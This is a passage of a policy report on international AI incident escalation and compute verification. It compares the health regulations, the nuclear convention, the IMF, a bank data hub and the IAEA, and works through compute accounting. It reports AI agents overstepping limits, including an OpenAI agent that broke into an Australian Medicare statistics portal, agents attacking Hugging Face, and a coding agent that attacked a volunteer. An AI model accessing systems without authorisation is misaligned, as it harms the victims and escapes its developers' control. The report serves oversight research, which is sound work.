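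The walkthroughs are more useful for the problems they exposed, including contradictions in the study itself. The framework is supposed to cover every field, but the assessors discarded the targeting case, probably the most severe of the ten, under a military exclusion. The researchers suggest referring such cases elsewhere and at least keeping a record of them. In the ricin case, nobody knew whether the suspect had used an AI system. Under the framework's first question, a doubtful case should stay under investigation, but the assessors discarded this one immediately. If investigators had confirmed that a model gave expert help, the same plot would have been escalated immediately.

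Two passages explain the Grok case differently. According to one, the severity question caught it once the assessors had combined the harm from all the images. According to the other, neither Grok nor the chatbot case reached the "severe" level in any category, and the severity question is "essentially non-functional" for psychological harm and manipulation. The scale describes tangible losses well but distress badly, and it scores harm to a child the same as harm to an adult. Both cases escalated anyway because the harm crossed borders, so the order of the questions made up for the weak severity question.

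### Four patterns of under-detection

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) summarises the first version of the study, which found three ways that existing rules can miss incidents. The second version adds a fourth.

The best known approach is to wait for confirmed harm. But a developer whose model weights are stolen may know about the theft without being able to see what the thieves do with the weights. By the time somebody connects a death to the stolen model, it may be too late to contain the harm. The researchers would escalate without confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see the whole path from the first failure to the victims. They apply this test in their three emergencies.

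Another problem is judging every incident alone. One fake image might count as a minor or substantial harm, while a flood of them is severe. The EU's and California's definitions have no rule for adding such cases up. DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for financial firms, already has one. It treats incidents with the same apparent root cause as a single major incident if together they cross its thresholds within six months. A bank can usually see all of its own incidents, but an AI developer can't see its competitors', so only a central body with reports from several companies could find most patterns that run across models.

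Some legal definitions are also too hard to apply quickly. An engineer responding to an incident can't readily tell whether it is an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. DORA sets numerical thresholds for financial firms, such as more than 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' disruption or losses above €100,000. The researchers want AI regulators to choose measurable stand-ins for the legal categories before an incident happens. Companies might then watch only the stand-ins and overlook a serious breach that scored low on them.

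The second version adds a pattern for harm that has no beginning or end, and so no single event to report. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of problems such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Because the product is used almost everywhere, the answer to question 6 would also be "escalate" every week, until nobody paid attention. The researchers borrow a solution from financial supervisors, who expect some fraud and react when losses rise above a set tolerance. Doing the same for chatbots would require an agreed normal rate, and at present each developer in effect sets its own.

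All four patterns reflect what the study calls detection asymmetry, in which developers hold nearly all of the early evidence for most types of incident and have the least incentive to share it. The Russian influence campaign shows a different gap. It produced no signal in any developer's systems, so even perfect sharing between AI companies would not have revealed it. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found it.

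### The Medicare breach under the eight questions

The study dates from April 2026, two months before the Medicare intrusion, so the case is a fair test of rules written without it in mind.

The first two questions are easy to answer, since an AI agent caused the intrusion and the portal was civilian. The emergencies in question 3 are less clear. No weapon or stolen weights were involved, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI had "confirmed ability" to stop its agent. The researchers decided that the developer of the coding agent that attacked a volunteer did have this ability, because it could still have intervened. OpenAI could presumably have ended the Medicare run too, if it had known what the agent was doing. A stricter assessor might say that OpenAI had no confirmed ability to stop the agent, because it missed the intrusion for nearly eight weeks.

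Question 4 covers related incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, a little over three weeks after the Medicare intrusion. That is close enough to fall within the 30-day window, so the two incidents count together if they had a common technical cause, such as the same weakness in OpenAI's test environments. Together they caused harm in Australia and to a company in the United States, and harm in two jurisdictions is enough to escalate. But the study doesn't make clear where the window starts, and an assessor in Canberra who counted 30 days back from the September email would find the July attack too old.

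Taken alone, the intrusion did too little damage to pass the severity question. The harm was confined to Australia and had stopped. Some of it was permanent, since the agent's developer had already seen the files, but this had no obvious consequences for other countries. That leaves question 8, where the closest comparison among the ten incidents is Moltbook, which caused little actual harm and became an alert because a malicious visitor could have done far more. An agent that can run commands on a government server is a similar warning. A sceptic would discard the case, arguing that severe harm was never close because the portal held aggregate statistics.

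Three careful assessors could therefore reach three different results. An alert seems the best of them, because other governments needed the technical details more than an emergency meeting. But a government that used the framework and chose "discard" would not tell the others.

The framework also sets no deadline. It applies only once somebody has detected an incident, and the researchers deliberately left detection delay out of the criteria because it describes the monitoring rather than the incident. If OpenAI had followed the eight questions exactly but begun on 10 September, Australia would have heard no sooner. The framework gives little weight to the fact that the only people able to stop the agent were in another country. Question 6 covers whether containment needs action abroad, but only while harm is still spreading.

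### Disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents

For decades, governments have run warning systems for events that cross borders. The International Health Regulations, which took effect in their current form in 2007, bind nearly every country through the World Health Organization (WHO). A state's officials assess whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO. Smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, new subtypes of human influenza and SARS are always notifiable, without this assessment.

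A state must assess urgent reports within 48 hours and notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the event, even if it doesn't know the cause. Countries that find imported cases of a disease should tell the WHO too, within 24 hours where practicable, so a warning doesn't depend only on the country where the outbreak began. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports by asking the government concerned to verify them.

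A 24-hour reporting rule doesn't guarantee that warnings arrive within 24 hours. According to its own timeline, the WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a public statement by the city's health commission. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations call for at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Delay can also happen after notification. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August.

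The nuclear warning system began after a failure to warn other countries of the Chernobyl accident on 26 April 1986. The outside world first learned of the release two days later, from Swedish monitoring. Five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relays warnings, and both it and its member states must keep a contact point open at all times.

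Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state's duty to notify doesn't depend on how severe the accident is at home. The IAEA's seven-level severity scale came later and serves to inform the public. The convention has not made every state report its accidents. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106, and no state accepted responsibility for the release.

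| | Health regulations | Nuclear convention | AI incidents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must give notice | States | States | Companies, under some laws |
| Trigger | Two of four questions, or a listed disease | A release that could affect another state | Mostly severe harm |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" | Hours to 15 days, or none |
| Contact | National office reachable at all times | Contact points open at all times | Varies; a public mailbox in the Medicare case |
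| Independent detection | Patients, doctors and laboratories | Radiation monitors in other countries | Sometimes the victim; often only the developer's logs |

### What carries over to AI

The permanent contact point is the easiest feature to copy. Each government would name one office that answers at any hour and share its contact details with AI companies and other governments. This requires no treaty or agreement on what counts as an incident. In the Medicare case, it could have saved the days the email took to reach the cyber agency through Services Australia.

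A cap on assessment time would resolve the dispute between Singapore and OpenAI. Under the health regulations, a state may investigate before it notifies, but only for two days. If the same limit had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, Australia would have learned of the incident by 15 August, while the investigation was still under way. OpenAI could then have corrected its early statements as it learned more.

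The short list of events that always count can also be applied to AI, and the study's three emergencies are modelled on it. Those three would not have covered the Medicare intrusion. A list for AI could add unauthorised access by an agent to a system in another country. This follows the nuclear convention, under which crossing a border can matter more than severity. OpenAI could have established from its logs that its agent had entered an Australian government server, but judging how serious the damage was took weeks. The rule has to be limited to unauthorised access because agents constantly visit foreign websites, and a rule about borders alone would cover nearly everything they do.

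If governments relayed warnings through one body, they would not have to negotiate separate arrangements with one another. The body would only need to receive and forward notices, a much smaller role than inspecting companies.

The duty on states would work badly for AI incidents. A health ministry hears about outbreaks from doctors and laboratories, and a nuclear regulator licenses every power plant, but the US government has no comparable view of what happens inside an AI company's test environment. A treaty requiring the United States to notify Australia within 24 hours would have achieved nothing in June, because neither of the two governments knew about the intrusion, and OpenAI didn't either. Companies would first need a duty to look for such incidents and report them to their own government.

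Governments are also less able to detect AI incidents independently. Radiation reaches a neighbour's monitors whether or not the responsible government admits to a release, and a new disease eventually appears in foreign hospitals. An agent's intrusion leaves traces on the victim's server, but Services Australia had those traces for 84 days without noticing them.

Governments have little need for an emergency line to share compute records. A large training run takes weeks or months and its developer plans it well in advance, so learning about it a week late does another government little harm. Confidential exchange between regulators, which Article 78 allows, suits compute figures better. But if someone discovered an undeclared training run that broke an international agreement, other governments would want to know quickly, while the run could still be stopped.

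## What could an international body be allowed to see?

Two regulators that exchange files learn about each other's companies, but neither can see a failure spreading through ten countries. An international body could, if governments gave it enough information. Deciding how much to share is difficult because almost every step that lets the body conclude more also exposes more secrets.

### Seven kinds of access

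| What the body sees | What it could conclude | Main secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | What each country admits to | Few, unless one or two firms make up the total |
| Confidential national summaries | Whether countries count in the same way; which sectors have the most incidents or chips | Security: weak sectors, strategic capacity |
| Individual reports with names removed | Whether the same kind of failure recurs in several countries | Commercial and personal, if readers can guess the names |
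| Full reports | Whether one model is behind several incidents; whether two countries reported the same event | Commercial; security, if a flaw is still open |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Whether gaps and contradictions have an innocent explanation | Whatever the answers contain |
| Logs and models | Why an incident happened; whether a training run matches its declaration | Personal data in conversations; code and model weights |
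| On-site inspection | Whether a site holds more than its operator declared | Everything in the building, including other customers' work |

Even a published total can reveal how much computing power a single company used. Suppose a country announces that its two frontier developers used 5 × 10^26 FLOP between them last year. The one that used 2 × 10^26 can work out that its rival used 3 × 10^26. Statistical offices commonly withhold a figure that covers fewer than three firms. If they applied that rule to training runs above 10^26 FLOP, probably only the United States and China could publish a total.

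Confidential summaries avoid this problem because only the body reads them. A government could break down its incidents by sector and its computing capacity by chip model and owner. The body would notice if one country counted chips by location and another by owner, and could correct for it. But it could not tell when two countries had counted the same incident, because the incident would only add one to each country's total. Security officials may object even to a summary that names no company, because a table showing that most of a country's incidents affect water utilities would interest an enemy.

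To match incidents across borders, the body needs individual reports. Removing names hides an organisation's identity when many others fit the same description, as with a bank whose chatbot gave bad advice. It would not have worked for the June 2026 incident in which an agent broke into a national health insurer's statistics portal. It works worst for compute reports, since only a handful of companies could have finished a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in a given spring. The body could replace each company's name with a permanent code, which would reveal when three incidents came from the same developer. But anyone who identified the developer in one report could then identify it in the other two.

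With full reports, the body would not have to guess, and it could check whether a country applies its own definitions. The reports are most dangerous before the flaw they describe is fixed. An early report on the Medicare intrusion could have shown readers how to run commands on an Australian government server, and a body holding hundreds of such reports would be an obvious target for hackers. The body could wait until a flaw is fixed to ask for technical details, but then its warning to other governments would come late.

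A right to ask questions could be more useful to an international body than access to more documents. If a developer declares a run that used only a third of the operations its chips could have performed, it might be able to explain the gap in a paragraph, without handing over any files. A refusal to answer would also be informative. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation.

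Logs can show why an agent acted as it did, but they may also contain users' medical questions and business plans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes black-box access to a model, in which an auditor uses it as a customer would, and white-box access, which can extend to reading the weights and retraining the model. Leaked weights would do far more damage than a leaked report, because anyone who obtained them could run the model.

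Without inspections, an international body depends on what companies and states choose to hand over. It can catch a false declaration this way but can seldom show that nothing is missing. An inspector in a data centre can count the racks and may find some that the operator did not declare. The same building may hold the records of a bank and a defence ministry, so states usually insist on managed access, with agreed limits on where inspectors go and what they see. Inspectors can also account only for known sites. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task, and it falls partly to intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

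An international body needs different access for incidents than for compute. For incidents, individual reports and answers to the body's questions would be most useful. Visiting the building would add little because the evidence is in the logs. Confidential summaries would be enough to compare national computing capacity. A treaty that limited training runs would need inspections or some technical substitute, because a state that broke the limit would be unlikely to declare it.

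### What the OECD and the UN can see today

The OECD has the least intrusive kind of access, to material that is already public or that companies volunteer, such as news reports, cloud companies' offers and answers to its questionnaire on risk management. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes the OECD's common incident form as supporting both mandatory and voluntary reporting, though only a national government could make a report mandatory. OECD members promised in the organisation's founding convention to supply the information it needs for its tasks, but nobody has turned this general duty into a right to see AI incident files.

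In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess existing research and have no power to demand anything from a company or a state. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's main worry is that by the time scientific evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel's first thematic report, on AI agents, urges governments to introduce protections before researchers fully understand how incidents happen, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*.

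Access to unpublished incident reports would help the panel with this problem, but it could also weaken the panel's credibility. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues that scientific panels need to be close enough to governments to be useful and independent enough to be credible. Scientists who depended on governments for confidential files would find it harder to criticise those governments, and readers could not check conclusions drawn from secret evidence.

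In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want countries to share reports of serious safety incidents and want independent evaluators to have enough access to models to assess the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call is not binding and does not specify what the institution could inspect.

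On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted common terminology and comparable assessments. Participants discussed compute as something to share, proposing regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic amount to use. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The oversight body would therefore see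 only what states agreed to show it.

### Two designs for a treaty

Researchers have written much more detailed proposals. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed those published since 2023 and drew up their own, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. Governments would agree on a compute threshold, and developers above it would undergo audits of their models, information security and risk management. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

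This design would keep most secrets within each country. A country might not let foreigners examine the inside of its companies' models, so its own institute would examine them and other countries' institutes would accept the result. Those institutes would learn whether a model had passed without seeing its weights. Countries without an institute could rely on a regional one.

Recognising one another's results requires a lot of trust, however, since each institute would be judging companies that its own government may want to succeed. The tests are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. When they wrote, China had no single official institute, though five organisations together did similar work. One proposal in their review, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would avoid some of these problems by certifying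 countries instead of companies. The international body would need to see only a country's rules and how well its regulator applied them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would give inspectors far more. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. An approved run would go as follows:

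1. Before it starts, the state gives the treaty's technical body all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff read the material under supervision, through a system that logs access and guards against copying.
2. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must agree in writing, and neither may take data or storage devices away.
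3. The technical body may monitor the run, ask for saved copies of the model, and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to operate under continuous monitoring. This limit is about 1/47 of the limit in the US rule on remote access to chips. At full speed, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10^22. Secret runs above the ban threshold would therefore be very slow, but smaller runs that should have been reported could still go undetected.

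The draft agreement requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, the second requirement would let both governments obtain a saved copy of a French company's model if that model needed approval. The MIRI team accepts that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. It suggests starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

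| Body or proposal | Access to incident data | Access to compute data | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | News reports | Public cloud offers | Operating |
| UN scientific panel | Existing research | Existing research | Operating |
| Finland–Norway call | Shared reports of serious incidents | "Verification", not yet defined | Political appeal |
| Framework proposed at Bridgetown | Lessons from incidents and near misses | Not defined | Proposed for agreement within a year |
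| Conditional AI safety treaty | Not its main subject | Audits of developers above a threshold | Research proposal |
| MIRI draft | Not its main subject | Code, data, saved models and continuous inspection | Research proposal |

### Where the United States, China and the EU stand

The US government has opposed anything resembling a global regulator. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to centralise control of AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel. The government prefers voluntary commitments, such as the safety code that US technology executives accepted in September. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* describes international regulation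 as little more than a "pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. But the United States agreed to an incident channel with China, and organisers expected a senior American diplomat at Bridgetown.

China says it favours global governance of AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, and stressed shared standards and help for developing countries. It did not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese developers. China, the United States, Britain and France were not among the first 22 signatories of the Finland–Norway call. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

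The EU is the most willing of the three and would initially have the most to share. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was among the first to sign, and the AI Act already requires many foreign developers to send the Commission compute estimates and reports of serious incidents. Passing these on might require a new legal basis, because Article 78 covers exchanges with foreign regulators and may not cover an international body that doesn't regulate anyone. France has promoted a separate Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

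### The case against a body with more access

The American objection is partly about control. A body that can see a company's reports may later want to tell the company what to do, and at the UN the two countries with the leading developers would each have one vote among almost 200. The MIRI draft addresses this by making the United States and China the only initial members of its governing council. That might attract them, but other states would then be submitting to inspections run by two powers. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power. They suggest, among other safeguards, requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

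Fears of espionage have a historical basis, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked under cover on the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. Posing as an AI inspector would be at least as tempting, because a few files could contain work that cost billions of dollars. The risk depends heavily on the kind of access. A spy in an office that received incident reports with delayed technical details would learn embarrassing things about companies, but one who could read training code would learn how to build their models. The danger of espionage is therefore a strong argument against the MIRI draft and a much weaker one against shared incident reports.

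Poorer states worry instead that they would supply data and get little back. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries six. A warning is of little use to a government with nobody to act on it. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD official complains that, apart from representatives of member countries, nobody from the Global South spoke when the Security Council discussed AI in September.

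In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with the WHO, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, governments agreed on a framework that linked sharing samples to receiving some of the benefits. An international AI body could offer a similar exchange, giving alerts, pooled data and help with investigations to any country that reports. The UN's 27 AI training centres and the proposed chip pools could be part of this exchange, although no government has yet made them conditional on reporting.

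Critics also object that a new institution would take too long. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, said that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking. The IPS Journal article, however, argues that governments can act quickly, and cites the International Energy Agency, created after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Both started with small groups of mostly wealthy countries, so they are better precedents for a club of countries than for a UN agency.

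A treaty like MIRI's draft faces a further objection. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that even if superintelligence would be catastrophic, supporters of a treaty would still need to show that it is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must act now. The paper finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book behind the draft, argues these two points far less fully than the danger itself.

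### The IMF: national data without company secrets

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world economy, can legally require its members to supply whatever information it considers necessary for its activities. Under Article VIII of its founding agreement, this includes at least a country's gold reserves, trade, national income and prices. But members do not have to supply enough detail to disclose the affairs of individual people or companies, and the IMF must allow for countries' differing ability to produce figures. Its staff also visit most members about once a year and question officials about the numbers. In 2013 the IMF censured Argentina over inaccurate inflation and growth figures, its first such censure, and lifted the censure three years later after Argentina had improved the figures.

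This arrangement would suit a count of AI chips by territory, and IMF-style visits would let analysts ask why a total had halved. The exemption for companies would be a problem in countries where one firm owns most of the chips, because the national total would reveal that firm's affairs. The arrangement would not work at all for checking a limit on training runs, because each run belongs to one company.

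For incidents, the body could require every state to file counts by type and severity, including zeros. This would improve on the patchy totals available now, and the allowance for states with limited ability to report would help poorer states take part. But a member could withhold the details another government needs to protect its own systems, such as which model failed and how.

### The bank data hub: reciprocal access

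During the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors struggled to see which banks were exposed to the same failing firms. The International Data Hub opened in 2013 at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel so that supervisors could share this kind of data. Each supervisor uses a standard form to collect figures from the largest banks in its own country, including their biggest exposures and sources of funding, so no bank has to give a foreign inspector access to its records. The hub combines the figures and sends reports to the supervisors who contributed, under a confidentiality agreement. Other authorities see less detailed figures, if any.

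Like these banks, frontier AI developers are few, very large and active in many countries. A compute hub could work in the same way, with each government collecting itemised training totals and chip holdings from its own companies. But few countries have a frontier developer, so a reciprocity rule that gave company data only to countries that contribute it would limit access to the United States, China and perhaps a few others. Counting data centres as a contribution would extend access to countries such as Malaysia.

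Reciprocity would work better for incident data, because a country needs no AI industry to contribute. Australia, as the victim, could have supplied the Medicare report and received reports on break-ins by similar agents elsewhere in return. The hub could also limit access by purpose. A health regulator might see full reports about medical systems but only summaries of attacks on power grids. The slow, regular schedule used for banking data would not suit incidents, however. A hub that distributed incident reports every quarter would provide a useful record, but its warnings would come too late.

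### The IAEA: from declared material to undeclared activity

The IAEA has the strongest access of the three. Under the usual safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts, measure the material and seal containers. Scher and colleagues quote the agency's figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The agreements require the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

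For years, nuclear inspectors concentrated on what states had declared, and in Iraq they missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors uncovered it after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly without finding anything wrong in its declared accounts.

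In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept. States that accept it must also describe their uranium mines, their research on nuclear fuel, their production of key equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take swabs to detect traces of enriched uranium. The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial or security secrets, but it must still let the inspectors check what they came to check.

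The added access lets the IAEA draw a broader conclusion. For a country with only the basic agreement, it normally reports that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For a country with the protocol, it can complete a wider evaluation and then report that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use.

Nuclear safeguards are the closest match for compute. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and seal, and an AI version of the Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could require states to declare data centres under construction as well as those in operation. But a chip need not retain any trace of last month's training run, whereas a swab can reveal that someone enriched uranium in a room. The IAEA's mandatory inspections also exempt the five states that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers, although these states accept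 some inspections voluntarily. The same exemption in an AI agreement would leave out the United States and China, where most of the largest training runs take place.

Safeguards are a poor model for reporting AI incidents, because they check whether a state has kept a promise, and most AI incidents break no promise between states. The IAEA handles nuclear plant events separately, through a reporting system it runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Only participating countries can see the full reports. An AI body could also separate incident reporting from inspections, because companies would be more willing to describe a near miss to an office that shared no files with treaty inspectors.

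### When the IAEA finds a violation

The IAEA's inspectors report a suspected violation to the Director General, who takes it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct any violation and reports non-compliance to all members and to the UN Security Council. It can also cut off technical help or suspend a member's privileges. Only the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

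A country can refuse access, be declared non-compliant, and still go on to do what inspections were meant to prevent. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused. The agency's board declared the country non-compliant within weeks, but North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The process can also be slow. Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz became public in August 2002, but the board did not find the country non-compliant until September 2005 and did not refer it to the Security Council until the following February. A developer could complete many prohibited training runs in those three and a half years.

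The MIRI draft would require a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to hold a challenge inspection, which is one prompted by evidence of a violation. A single country could face up to 20 a year. But the decision requires consensus in a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft models these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Even with that rule, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention.

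## How could a compute declaration be checked?

Suppose a developer truthfully declares that it trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP but leaves out a second model that took twice as much. Its declaration is correct but incomplete.

An inspector can check whether a declaration is correct by comparing what it states, such as a date or a number of chips, with records and machines. Checking whether it is complete is harder, because the inspector has to show that nothing else happened, in this building or any other. That is impossible for most activities. Compute is a partial exception, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and each chip can do only a limited amount of work per hour. If inspectors know where the chips are and what they were doing, they can rule out a large secret run.

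Baker and colleagues divide the job into four checks:

1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared work obeys the rules, for example by staying below a limit.
3. Known clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody is hiding a large cluster.

Checks 3 and 4 show whether the declaration is complete. A state that meant to cheat would look for the weakest of the four checks, so strong evidence on three is of little use if evidence on the other is poor. The researchers cover only computing jobs that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, since smaller jobs could fall within the margin of error.

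No government makes any of these checks on training compute today. The EU, the UK and the United States, under its now-revoked executive order, all relied on companies' own figures, and Ansari found that none had an independent technical way to test them.

### An account for one data centre

In a hypothetical example of compute accounting, an operator has 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and an international agreement bans undeclared training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. The account covers 100 days.

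The operator first enters every chip's serial number and location in a registry, and inspectors then visit to check a random sample of the entries. If 1,000 of the site's 50,000 chips were missing, a sample of 150 serial numbers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Cameras can monitor the chips between visits. Over 100 days, the site's capacity is 50,000 × 24 × 100, or 120 million chip-hours.

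The operator then declares what the chips did. For each training run, the developer keeps the code, the data, the settings and a series of saved copies of the model.

Inspectors check the training run by repeating small parts of it. They pick a saved copy at random, continue the training from there with the declared code and data, and see whether they arrive at the next saved copy. Suppose the copies divide the run into 1,000 stretches and the inspectors repeat 30. They would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false stretch if a tenth of the stretches were false, and a 26% chance if only one in a hundred were, though a fabrication that small would free very little computing power. Repeating the 30 stretches would take about a million chip-hours, or a little over 100 days on a separate cluster of 400 H100s.

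A match is convincing only if the developer could not have faked the saved copies afterwards. Researchers have proposed further tests to rule this out, such as requiring the developer to start from random values and feed in the data in random order. Random ordering suits pre-training better than some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own data as it learns.

Finally, the inspectors add up the work they have verified and subtract it from the site's capacity. All figures are in millions of chip-hours.

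| Activity | Declared | Verified | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| Answering customers' questions | 56 | 53 | 3 |
| Research experiments | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Idle or under repair | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| **Total** | **120** | **108** | **12** |

The training run has 7 million unexplained chip-hours because the inspectors cautiously assume that its chips ran at around 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues give as common for training. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at 50% utilisation 6 × 10^25 FLOP needs 33 million chip-hours, and the inspectors accept only that many of the 40 million declared. The developer may have run its chips inefficiently, but the inspectors would see the same figures if it had used the other 7 million chip-hours for something else. In the other rows, the operator had not stored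 some customers' questions, and its researchers had kept poor records of some failed experiments. Electricity meters confirmed the idle time.

### How large a remainder would matter

The number of unexplained chip-hours that could contain a forbidden run depends on how fast the chips might have worked:

chip-hours needed = 10^26 ÷ (3,600 × operations per second × utilisation)

With 16-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 56 million chip-hours, or 46% of the site's capacity over the 100 days. H100s work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a run that used only 8-bit numbers would need 28 million, or 23%. Even at the chips' theoretical peak speed, that run would need 14 million, so the 12 million unexplained chip-hours in the example are too few for a run of this size.

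The conclusion holds only for this site and these 100 days. If a tenth of the site's capacity went unexplained for a full year, that would be 44 million chip-hours, enough for the run in 8-bit. Five such sites would have a total of 60 million unexplained chip-hours in 100 days, enough for the run even in 16-bit if the developer could link them. Verifiers would have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across all the sites a state or company controls, over as long a period as a run might last.

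A lower limit would also require a declaration to leave far fewer chip-hours unexplained. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, needs less than 6 million chip-hours on the 16-bit assumption, about half the number left unexplained in the example.

An unexplained remainder is a reason to ask questions, but an honest operator may have an ordinary explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, then demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area. Temporary shutdowns and partial penalties would come later.

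Operators could also limit the connections between some chips so that inspectors need not account for their work. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while groups of chips answering separate customers' questions exchange little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without reading any code. If the operator in the example did this with the chips that serve customers, inspectors would not have to re-run any of that work. But the slow connections would hamper services that handle images or video, and new methods of training over slow connections could make the limits useless.

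### Chips outside the account

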